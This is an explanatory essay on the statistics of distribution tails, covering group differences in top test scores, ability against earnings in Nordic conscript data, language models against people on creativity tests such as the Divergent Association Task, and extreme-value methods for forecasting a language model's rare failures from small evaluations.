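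About as many girls as boys took part in the search, which rules out the third explanation, at least in its simple form. At a second threshold, the top 0.5%, the difference in averages would produce a ratio of about 6.7 and the difference in spread a ratio of about 3.6, but the real ratio was 2.61. Normal curves can match both observed ratios only if the boys' variance was 1.6 times the girls' and the girls' average was 0.3 SD higher than the boys'. Hyde and colleagues later found nothing close to either value in ordinary schools. More likely, the scores were not normally distributed that far above the average, or the children who entered the search were an unusual sample.

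Results from the lowest scorers would be more useful than another ratio from the top. If boys have a higher average and the same spread, there should be fewer boys than girls among the lowest scorers. If they have the same average and a greater spread, there should be more. Talent searches cannot supply this evidence because they admit only children who have already done well.

Comparing only the top players can give the wrong idea of which group is better on average, as it does in Indian chess. ChessBase's *What gender gap in chess?* reports that Humpy Koneru, ranked 15th in the country, was the only woman in the Indian top 20. Yet the average rating was higher for women than for men, at 1466 compared with 1434.

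Even if we knew each group's average, spread and size exactly, we would not know what caused them. Extra training can raise a group's average, and it can also widen the spread if only some members receive it. Group size has its own causes. Chabris and Glickman found that girls made up 17% of American players aged 5 to 15, while women made up about 2% of those over 35. They found no sign that women give up chess more readily than comparable men, and where girls made up more than half of the young players, boys and girls started with almost equal ratings. Howard, however, found a substantial gap in Georgia, where women play in unusually large numbers. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the American figures describe children and the Georgian ones describe rated players. A gap could develop later through practice, coaching or differences in who keeps playing.

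This also limits what Bilalić and colleagues can conclude about culture. If girls avoid chess clubs because they feel unwelcome there, the shortage of female players is a cultural effect, and so is the gap that "follows from numbers". Biological differences in interest would also affect the gap by changing how many women play. In *The Gender Equality Paradox in Chess*, Bréda and Napp (2023) studied 768,480 competitive players from 91 countries and found that girls make up a smaller share of young players in countries with more equality between the sexes. An earlier analysis of the same data had attributed this pattern to differences in players' average age, but Bréda and Napp found that it persists when they account for each player's age.

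## Ability and earnings: why the highest on one measure are rarely the highest on another

Even when two measures rise together, the person who ranks highest on one seldom ranks highest on the other. This matters for questions such as whether the cleverest people are also the richest. Gregory Lewis described the pattern in his essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014). Players in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of taller American men do not play there. The players who hit the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best of their time.

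One possible explanation is that a good quality becomes harmful in excess, as when extreme height makes a basketball player less agile. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common. But so many pairs of measures have different top scorers that he looks for a single explanation that could cover them all.

### The ellipse and the toy model

On a graph with ability on the horizontal axis and earnings on the vertical, each person is a point. If both measures are normally distributed and tend to rise together, the points form a tilted ellipse. The ellipse narrows as the correlation, r, rises from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relationship). Unless r is 1, the ellipse has rounded ends, so its rightmost point (the highest ability) is lower than its topmost point (the highest earnings).

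Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally important, and more of either never reduces wealth. He compares 10 people who are 4 SD above the mean in intelligence with about 500 who are 3 SD above it. The first group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the 10 is expected to be 1.54 SD above the mean in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.04 SD above it. Adding the two traits gives 5.54 for the top person in the first group and 6.04 for the top person in the second, so the richest person will probably come from the second group.

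In a population of a million, the richest person in this model is expected to be 4.86 SD above the mean in wealth but only about 3.4 SD above it in intelligence. About 290 people would be more intelligent than that.

### The formula

Measure both variables in SDs from their means. If they follow normal curves with correlation r, people who score x on one have an average of

r × x

on the other, and their scores on it have an SD of √(1 − r²). With r = 0.5, people at +4 on the first measure average +2 on the second, with an SD of 0.87. Reaching +4 on the second measure as well would take a score 2.3 of these smaller SDs above their average, and about 1% of them manage it.

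| Correlation | Average on the second measure for people at +4 on the first | Share of them above +4 on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | 1% |
| 0.7 | +2.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | +3.6 | 18% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the first measure accounts for a quarter of the variance in the second, because the share is r². Lewis gives the same example of +4 and +2 but mistakenly says the share is half.

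One per cent is a small chance, but it is about 330 times the chance for a random member of the population. Lewis applies the same reasoning to choosing a charity. The charity with the highest estimated benefit is probably not the best one, and its true benefit is probably lower than the estimate. It is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

Statisticians call the fall from +4 to +2 regression to the mean. People at +4 in ability average +2 in earnings, and people at +4 in earnings average +2 in ability, so the fall can occur without anything holding back the able or the rich. It describes the average at a given score, and it happens at +1 as well as at +4. Whether the same person comes top on both measures also depends on the number of people. In a class of five, one pupil could easily be best at both reading and arithmetic. A country has thousands of people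 just below the top on one measure, and some of them will be exceptional on the other.

The result also depends on the shape of the tails. Suppose wealth is the sum of savings from salary, which follow a normal curve, and investment gains, which follow a power law. The largest investment gain will usually be far larger than anyone's savings, so the richest person will usually be the one with the largest gain and rarely the one with the most savings.

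### Selection on a sum of traits

A university that admits applicants on the total of two test scores rejects everyone who is low on both. It admits some with a high first score and a modest second one, some with the reverse, and few with very high scores on both. Among admitted students, a high score on one test therefore tends to go with a lower score on the other, even if the two scores rise together among all applicants. This effect, called Berkson's paradox, may also lead someone who meets only successful people to conclude that talent and hard work exclude each other.

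The size of the effect follows from the fact that selection on the sum of two scores reduces the spread of the sum but not the spread of their difference. If k is the fraction of the sum's variance that remains after selection, the correlation among those selected is

[k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] ÷ [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)].

Suppose two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5. Among people in the top half by total score, the variance of the total is 0.36 times its original value, and the correlation between the two scores falls to about 0.04. It is −0.33 among the top 10% and −0.55 among the top 1%. A commenter on Lewis's essay had heard that SAT math and verbal scores are positively correlated overall but negatively correlated within individual schools, because each school attracts students with similar totals.

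Observers can thus mistake the effects of selection for a trade-off. In Lewis's toy model, intelligence and conscientiousness are independent, but they would be negatively correlated among the rich.

### Top earners in Sweden

Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, which makes it possible to compare ability with later earnings on a large scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the test scores of about 59,000 men with their average wages over 11 years around the age of 40. The men took the test at 18 or 19 and entered the labour force between 1991 and 2003, according to Wash Park Prophet (2023), a blog that quotes the paper's methods.

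Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) describe the test in their own study of Swedish conscripts, *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*. The test's four parts cover reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension, and the military combines the results into a score from 1 to 9.

Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 (600,000 kronor) a year. Above that, it stayed level at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in earnings. Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker plateau when they used occupational prestige instead of wages.

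The plateau is better established than the dip, because the top 1% of 59,000 men is about 590 people, and chance alone could move their average by about 0.08 SD in either direction.

If ability and earnings follow normal curves after earnings are converted to ranks, the formula predicts that average ability will keep rising in proportion to earnings, all the way up. With a correlation of 0.4, men around the 90th percentile of earnings would average about +0.5 in ability, and the top 1%, who average +2.7 in earnings, would average about +1.1. An imperfect correlation is therefore enough to explain a modest average among the highest earners, but the plateau needs a further explanation.

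### The results from Finland and Norway

In a preliminary paper, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. His most restricted sample contains 336,000 men, with earnings measured between the ages of 35 and 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves look much alike up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but the Finnish curve keeps climbing beyond it. On average, men at the 80th percentile of earnings were at about the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th were at the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th.

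Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then published a paper on more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, in the same journal as the Swedish study. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1% of earners scored about 1 SD higher than median earners in both countries. Average ability rose most steeply across the highest percentiles of earnings.

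This steepness is less remarkable than it sounds. Percentiles near the top of a normal curve are much further apart in SDs than percentiles near the middle, so a constant slope in SDs looks steeper and steeper when plotted against percentiles. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula gives average ability percentiles of about 60, 65 and 78 for the three Finnish groups, close to the 60, 68 and 80 that Terviö found. (It fits less well lower down, since average ability hardly changed below the 40th percentile of earnings.)

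The spread of ability is stronger evidence that ability matters more at the top. The formula implies the same spread at every level of earnings. In Finland, the middle half of the men's scores spanned about 1.5 SD in the lower half of earners but only 0.9 SD in the top 1%. Bratsberg and colleagues also found that men with the lowest scores were almost absent among top earners. High earnings therefore seem to require a certain level of ability more than exceptional ability.

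Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes Marginal Revolution, thinks these results support the claim that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart, but an average at the 80th percentile does not show this. In Terviö's data, 71% of the top 1% of earners did not have the highest of the nine marks. The top 1% is a much broader group than the "very top" Cowen has in mind, though, and we can infer little from these averages about the richest hundred people in a country.

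### What could produce a plateau

A measurement ceiling in the test is not a good explanation for the Swedish plateau. Its effect should be small when the average is only +1. Suppose the test records nothing above +2, and top earners' true scores have an SD of 0.9. If their true average rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the measured average would still rise by about 0.4. If a ceiling were hiding a rise in ability, the share of men with the highest mark should also increase. But according to Terviö, the Swedish study found that this share was flat above the 90th percentile of earnings and fell steeply above the 97th. Finland also uses a nine-point scale and shows no plateau, and replacing that scale with a much finer score barely changed the Finnish curve.

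Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a plateau because they thought family background and early luck would dominate at the top. University of Amsterdam (2023), announcing the study, also points to luck and the social environment a person is born into. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model of this process that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. Simulated people go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. If this effect is strong, the people with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled people would have succeeded anyway, but they are rare. Moderately skilled people are common enough that a few get an early run of luck that carries them past everyone else.

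For luck to flatten the curve of ability against earnings only at the top, it must have a heavier tail than ability, so that an extreme result is more likely to come from extraordinary luck than from extraordinary ability. If luck follows a normal distribution and simply adds to ability, it lowers the correlation, but average ability still rises steadily with earnings. Success that leads to more success can produce the heavier tail. If this explained the highest earnings, abilities in the top group should vary widely, because luck would bring in men of all kinds. In Finland and Norway they vary less than elsewhere, which counts against the explanation there. Luck may still play a larger part in Sweden, but it is not clear why.

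Traits that the test does not measure, such as motivation and social skill, also affect earnings. Like ordinary luck, they lower the correlation between ability and earnings without causing a plateau, unless they become more important than ability in the best-paid jobs. In that case, average ability should level off near the top while these other traits continue to rise. Finnish conscripts also take a personality test, which covers traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Average scores on both tests rose with earnings, and more steeply near the top, so there is no sign in Finland that personality becomes more important than ability in the best-paid jobs.

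The Swedish study's use of wages could also contribute to the plateau. Bastani and colleagues found that ability predicted Swedish men's capital income, such as dividends and capital gains, almost three times as strongly as it predicted their labour earnings. If the ablest of the rich receive much of their income from investments or from companies they own, some of them will be missing from the top wage group, and the plateau should shrink or disappear when all income is counted. Terviö also suspects errors in separating earnings from capital income, because these would mainly affect the highest earners. But excluding business income from the Finnish data made little difference.

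Terviö also considers that Swedes took the test before military service, while Finns took it in the first weeks of service. If some future high earners in Sweden made little effort, their scores would be poor measures of their ability. He calls the difference between the countries a mystery and says he cannot think of an economic mechanism for it. Because Norway's results resemble Finland's, the plateau looks more like a peculiarity of the Swedish data or of Sweden than a general fact about high earners.

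### Ability within the top 1%

Even a real plateau would not mean that ability stops helping people beyond a certain point, because Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people are at each level of earnings. Finding out whether extra ability pays requires looking at how much people earn at each level of ability.

High ability can make a man much more likely to become a top earner even if most top earners don't have it. Suppose 5% of the men in the top 4% by ability reach the top 1% of earners, against 0.83% of all other men. High ability then makes reaching the top 1% six times as likely. But the other men outnumber the high-ability men 24 to 1, so they make up four fifths of the top earners.

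Terviö found that Finnish men's average earnings rose with ability at every level, slightly more steeply at the top. He also cites a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 children from the talent searches, all in the top 1% at age 12, for more than 25 years. Those with higher scores went on to more creative achievements, in literature as well as in science and technology. The balance between a child's mathematical and verbal scores helped to predict the field. Because all of these children were far above average, the results are evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold.

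These follow-ups are compatible with the highest scorer rarely being the most successful person, because higher scores can still bring more success on average. Higher scores can also look less important than they are in a group chosen for high ability, because its members vary little in ability. If ability and achievement have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.18 within the top 1%. Within that group, each extra SD of ability still raises average achievement by half an SD, as it does elsewhere.

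### Extreme cases and the meaning of words

The essayist Scott Alexander extended Lewis's idea from measurements to concepts. He starts with happiness surveys, in which Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when they rate how meaningful their lives are. So far this is the ordinary statistical pattern, with countries instead of people and several related measures of wellbeing.

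He also claims that people learn what a word means from examples that fit more than one definition. A child hears that a rich man with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is not. These examples fit both a definition based on satisfaction with life and one based on pleasant feelings. Two people could learn different definitions and still agree about nearly every case. But they would disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier, even if neither is mistaken about the facts.

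Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Under most moral theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. But if you take each theory to its limit, you get completely different ideal worlds.

The statistical claim is about ability and earnings, which researchers can measure separately. Better data will help them identify who is highest on each, but it cannot settle which definition of happiness is correct if the ordinary cases from which people learned the word fit several definitions equally well.

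The formula also limits how far two measures can diverge. With a correlation of 0.5, people at +4 on one are still, on average, well above the mean on the other. This may not hold for concepts, because two concepts that agree on familiar cases may be uncorrelated in cases nobody has met. Alexander doubts that the comparison holds here. A person with an exceptionally strong grip usually has fairly strong arms, but the best possible world according to one moral theory may be appalling according to another.

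## Creativity tests: language models against average and exceptional people

Different tests also define creativity differently. On several of them, language models now match or beat the average person, but studies of the highest scores usually report that the best people still score higher. A person normally takes such a test once, while a model can answer the same question thousands of times, which makes a model's "best" harder to define.

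### Naming ten unlike words

The largest studies use the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which the psychologist Jay Olson developed. Participants name ten words that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. The words must be single nouns, excluding proper names and technical terms.

A computer then looks up each word's vector, a long list of numbers based on how often the word occurs near other words in a huge collection of text. Words from similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", have vectors that point in similar directions. The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is

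100 × (average distance over all pairs of words).

The usual version takes the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical maximum of about 110.

People who score high on the DAT also tend to do well on older tests such as the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The link with creativity in general is weaker. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas, had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. With a correlation that low, most top scorers on the DAT are unlikely to be among the most creative writers or inventors.

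### Average scores and top scores

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the scores of 100,000 English speakers who took the test on its website with those of a range of models, each of which took it 500 times. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored higher on average than people, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same. With its best setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But the top half of the human scores had a higher average than any model, including models released up to June 2025, and the top tenth averaged higher still.

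Dawei Wang, Difang Huang, Haipeng Shen and Brian Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, gave the same task to about 10,000 people on four continents and collected about 200,000 answers from models. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and models both averaged about 79. Human scores ranged from about 35 to 95, and model scores from 70 to 85. An early version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, describes people as ahead of models among the highest scores.

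The human lead is smaller than these descriptions suggest, although this looks like the familiar case of two groups with equal means and unequal spread. If scores are normally distributed, the top half of people average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 79th percentile. A model can therefore outscore three quarters of all people and still fall below the average of the top half. In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Olson said of the models that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them on this task". Twenty-eight percent of people outperformed GPT-4 at its best setting.

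The researchers also selected the top people using the same scores they compared with the models' averages, so regression to the mean would lower these people's scores on a second attempt. If the correlation between two attempts is 0.7, the top tenth, who averaged about 1.75 SD above the mean the first time, would average 1.2 SD the second time, and the top half would fall from 0.8 to 0.56. GPT-4's best average, at the 72nd percentile, corresponds to about 0.58 SD, so the top tenth would still be clearly ahead of it, but the top half would not be ahead.

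In the study by Wang and colleagues, human scores ranged more widely than model scores, mainly because of low scorers. The highest human score was about 10 points above the highest model score, while the lowest human score was about 35 points below the lowest model score. Some of the lowest scorers may have misunderstood the instructions or hurried. As with boys' scores on cognitive tests, a wider spread at the low end does not imply that more people score at the top.

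The same imbalance appears in a different test. Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, had models produce chains of 20 associated words from a given starting word. They scored each chain by the distances between its words and compared the results with existing data from people. The best human score was 0.850 and the best model score was 0.825. The lowest human score was 0.346 and the lowest model score was 0.689, a gap about 14 times as large.

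Qiu and Hu also compared the models with two human baselines. The leading models scored about as well as a representative sample of American adults, but professional actors scored higher than both. The choice of baseline also affects the writing tests of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues. Human haikus and film synopses covered a wider range of meaning than GPT-4's, but the human texts came from a poetry website and a film database, whose contributors are probably better writers than most people. The researchers conclude that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. Their DAT results only weakly support this, because they did not know participants' occupations.

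### Spread within a model and spread between people

Human scores vary mostly because of differences between people, who each took the test once, while one model's scores vary by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes it draw unlikely words more often, and at a low temperature it almost always picks the most likely word. Qiu and Hu set the temperature to zero for almost all their models, which removes nearly all the randomness. If a model gives the same answer every time, its scores have no spread, whether the answer is good or bad.

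GPT-4 often repeated words across lists. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. This repetition does not lower the score, because the DAT measures only the distances between words in the same list. A model could earn a high average by returning one excellent list a thousand times. Wang and colleagues measured variety across lists by drawing 1,000 words at random from the human lists and 1,000 from the models' lists. On average, the human samples contained 577 different words and the models' samples 181. The models' lower variety matters to a company whose employees all ask the same model for ideas, but it is not evidence that any single human list is better than a model's.

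Scores also vary widely between models. Haase and colleagues ran the DAT 100 times on each of 14 models and ranked every answer against 8,907 people. The best models averaged around the 82nd percentile and the worst the 23rd. The SD across all the models' answers was 26 percentile points, close to the 29 that people have by definition. Differences between the models' averages account for about 57% of that variance. The narrow range of 70 to 85 that HKU Bulletin reports therefore doesn't apply to models in general, and 85 can't be an upper limit, since GPT-4 averaged 85.6 in the other study.

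Emily Wenger's group at Duke University gave three verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. The content of the answers varied less from model to model than from person to person, according to heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. Consulting several models instead of one may therefore add little variety.

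Small changes in the prompt can change both the average and the spread of a model's scores. When Haase and colleagues named the DAT in the prompt, Claude 3.5 rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th, and its SD fell from 17 points to 14. The same change lowered a small DeepSeek model from the 33rd percentile to the 23rd. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's score by asking for words with varied etymologies. Wang and colleagues told models to answer as if they were Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, and their scores fell.

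Raising the temperature increased GPT-4's average score and reduced its repetition. But at high enough temperatures, Wang and colleagues got nonsense, according to *揭示人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的本质差异与协作潜力* (2025), a summary from one author's institute, the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science. A score for "AI" therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt and temperature.

### Keeping the best of many answers

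Since extra answers from a model cost little, a user can request a thousand and keep the best. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found GPT-4 ahead of 151 people on the DAT and two other tests. Haase and colleagues report that GPT-4's DAT scores had a mean of 84.6 and an SD of 3.05. If those scores follow a normal curve, the expected best of 10 lists is about 89, the best of 100 about 92 and the best of 1,000 about 94. The last figure is close to the highest score among the 10,000 people in the study by Wang and colleagues, which was roughly 95. Selecting the best list is easy on the DAT because the formula can score every list at once.

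Haase and colleagues' actual results are less favourable to the models. The best of their roughly 1,400 model answers beat 99.78% of the 8,907 people in the comparison group, so about 20 people did better. The best of 1,400 randomly chosen people would usually be at about the 99.96th percentile.

On the Alternative Uses Task, all 14 models averaged above the 65th percentile, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores. People do so 10% of the time, about 36 times as often. This comparison may understate what the models can do. Every request was for 100 ideas, but each model contributed either 56 or 112 scores, which suggests that each score covers a batch of ideas. If so, averaging would hide an occasional outstanding idea. The human baseline was also small, at 151 people.

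A study of product ideas found the opposite. Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023), in *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen*, collected 200 student ideas for a new product that college students might buy for under $50, and 200 more from GPT-4. Consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas had a higher average rating and made up 35 of the 40 best-rated. That is 17.5% of GPT-4's ideas and 2.5% of the students', a tail ratio of 7. If the ratings follow normal curves with equal spread, these percentages imply that the averages differ by about 1 SD.

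One reason for the difference is that consumers judged whether they wanted the product, so a sensible idea could do well without being unusual, while the DAT measures only how far apart words are in meaning. Girotra and colleagues also ranked all the ideas together and took the top 40 from the combined list, whereas Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the best people with all of a model's answers. The students were also not professional product designers, who might have held more of the top places.

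Comparing only the best answers can shrink a language model's lead over people on a creativity test. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Tom Cunningham, 2023) describes an experiment by Koivisto and Grassini in which people and GPT-4 suggested uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. GPT-4's answers averaged perhaps 1 SD above the human ones, but the gap was smaller when only each participant's best answer counted. People would gain more from dropping their weak answers if the quality of their answers varied more than GPT-4's.

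Outside a test, someone also has to recognise the best idea. If a judge's ratings correlate at r with true quality, the top-rated idea is on average r times as far above the mean as the best idea. With 100 ideas and a correlation of 0.5, the top-rated idea is on average 1.25 SD above the mean, compared with 2.5 SD for the best. Beyond a certain number of ideas, better judgement helps more than extra ideas. Having 1,000 ideas would raise the 1.25 SD only to 1.6, while a judge with a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 2.0 with the original 100.

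### Models from 2026

Most of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 35 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.6. Each model took the DAT 700 times. The human baseline was 26,585 people, whose scores had a mean of 80.9 and an SD of 6.6.

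Zhuo and colleagues studied whether larger models score higher, and they do not discuss how the models compare with the best people. But their statistical model includes a separate term for each family of models, so we can calculate the family averages from its coefficients, assuming that the models within a family gave equal numbers of valid answers.

| Family | Models tested | Average DAT score |
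|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral | 4 | 82.1 |
| Llama | 2 | 81.3 |
| *People* | – | *80.9* |
| ERNIE | 2 | 80.8 |
| Claude | 2 | 78.8 |
| GLM | 3 | 77.7 |
| ChatGPT | 5 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen | 11 | 70.0 |
| Pythia | 3 | 61.8 |

Kimi 2.6 is the only member of its family, so the family average of 83.5 is its own. If human scores are normally distributed, Kimi outscores about 65% of people, but the top half of people would average about 86, which is higher than Kimi's average. In other families, one model could score higher than the family average, and the data do not show how good the best of each model's 700 answers was. The study also omits some of the largest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available.

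Larger models scored higher overall, but the gains shrank as models grew. In the fitted curve, scores peak at about 95 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are about 3 points lower at a trillion. The exact peak is uncertain, partly because Zhuo and colleagues had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Low scores from advanced models may reflect how developers train them more than what they can do. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used a modified DAT that also accounts for how appropriate the words are. Smaller model families were often the most creative, while advanced ones tended to give more appropriate but less novel answers. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to behave as users want causes this difference. Claude 3.5 also scored 29 percentile points higher when the prompt named the test,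 which suggests that a model's ordinary answers can be well below its best.

### Imitating people and surpassing them

Shen told HKU Bulletin that the equal averages made sense, because language models learn from human data: "On average, they should score the same as us." Developers first train a model to predict the next word in text written mostly by people. The better it predicts, the more closely its answers match the mix of answers that people would give. By this argument, a perfect imitator would have the same average as people, and its best answers would be no better than theirs.

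The models in these studies did not imitate people perfectly. A perfect imitator would copy people's spread as well as their average. It would reach the human top tenth in one answer out of ten and write "car" in 1.4% of its lists, as people do, instead of "microscope" in 70%. The averages also differ far too much between models for imitation to be keeping them at the human level. The match at 79 is probably partly due to which models were chosen.

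Cunningham shows that a program trained only to imitate people can beat them. He considers questions with a correct numerical answer and measures performance by squared error, so a guess of 90 has a squared error of 100 if the correct answer is 100. A program can be superhuman by this measure in four senses.

| Sense | The program's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average of people's errors |
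| Medium | the error of people's averaged answer |
| Strong | the error of the best person overall |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question |

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 105 and 111. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 121, which average 82. The average guess is 102, and its squared error is only 4. The difference, 78, is the variance of the guesses. A program that learned to give the average guess would beat all three people on this question without any information they lacked. But if the second person had guessed 100, they would have beaten the program. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not an error that everyone shares.

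Cunningham calls this first mechanism noise reduction. The second is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a program that predicts the typical answer to each question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, but also like an astrologer on astrology. The program can combine what different people know even if no single person is best at everything. These two mechanisms can be enough for the first three senses.

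A program might meet the super-strong sense by interpolating, which means combining what two people know about neighbouring cases to answer a question between them. It might also have better priors, or starting assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham adds that the program's answer could then depend on how the question is worded. It might give the astronomers' answer if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but the correct answer if asked to continue a record of observations. He knew of no clear example of a language model doing this.

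Cunningham's last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgements but cannot put into words. For example, people can often recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. He cites a program that learned from people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

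Noise reduction is the least promising of these mechanisms for creative work, because averaging produces the most common answers and originality requires uncommon ones. Specialisation gives a model vocabulary and examples from every field. Tacit knowledge matters most, because it lets ratings guide both a model's training and the choice among its answers. Cunningham notes that on some tasks people's judgement defines success, so a program can at most be more consistent than they are. Working out what an ordinary sentence means is one such task. People also decide what counts as a good idea, but they can still rate a program's idea above all of their own.

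## Predicting a language model's rarest failures from a small test

Asking a language model the same question thousands of times can produce a few outstanding answers and a few terrible ones. Before releasing a model, a developer may test it on hundreds or thousands of queries. Users may then send it billions, so the failures that matter most may never have occurred in testing.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 query in 100,000, at random. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal no failure is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. In a million uses, the expected number of harmful answers is 10, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330, or about 3,000 failures per million uses.

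Failures can also be rare because the queries that cause them are rare. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to fail on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

### From near misses to a forecast

A small test can help predict rare failures even if none occur in it, because some queries come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, uses these differences to predict failures at a larger scale. For each test query, the researchers measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 500 will usually look safe if someone tries it once,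 but it is far riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a million.

The method converts each probability p into a score,

−log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.01% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −1.5, 50% becomes 0.4 and 99% becomes 4.6. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a rising line drawn through them would eventually reach impossible values. The score has no upper limit, and every score converts back into a valid probability.

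Next, the researchers take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, they assume that about 1 query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, and about 1 in 100 as high as the tenth. They plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives −(log n + b)/a. This is the score that 1 query in n should exceed, and it serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

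In the hypothetical example below, the score rises by 0.5 each time the share falls tenfold.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.03 | 0.05% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.03 | 6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.53 | 18% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.03 | 36% | forecast |

The riskiest query in the test fails about 1% of the time, but the line predicts that the riskiest of a million would fail about 36% of the time.

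The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen level of risk. It also helps estimate the probability of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Extreme value theory

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which works from the largest observations. Sums of many independent influences tend towards the normal curve, and a similar result holds for maxima. If the distribution of the largest of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Thin tails, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, lead to the Gumbel family, power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family, and some distributions with an upper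 limit lead to the Weibull family. A statistician can therefore describe the maximum using only the tail of the distribution.

For a Gumbel curve with centre μ and spread β, the share above x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).

When x is large, the inner exponential is a tiny number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The share is then close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), so its logarithm falls in a straight line as x rises.

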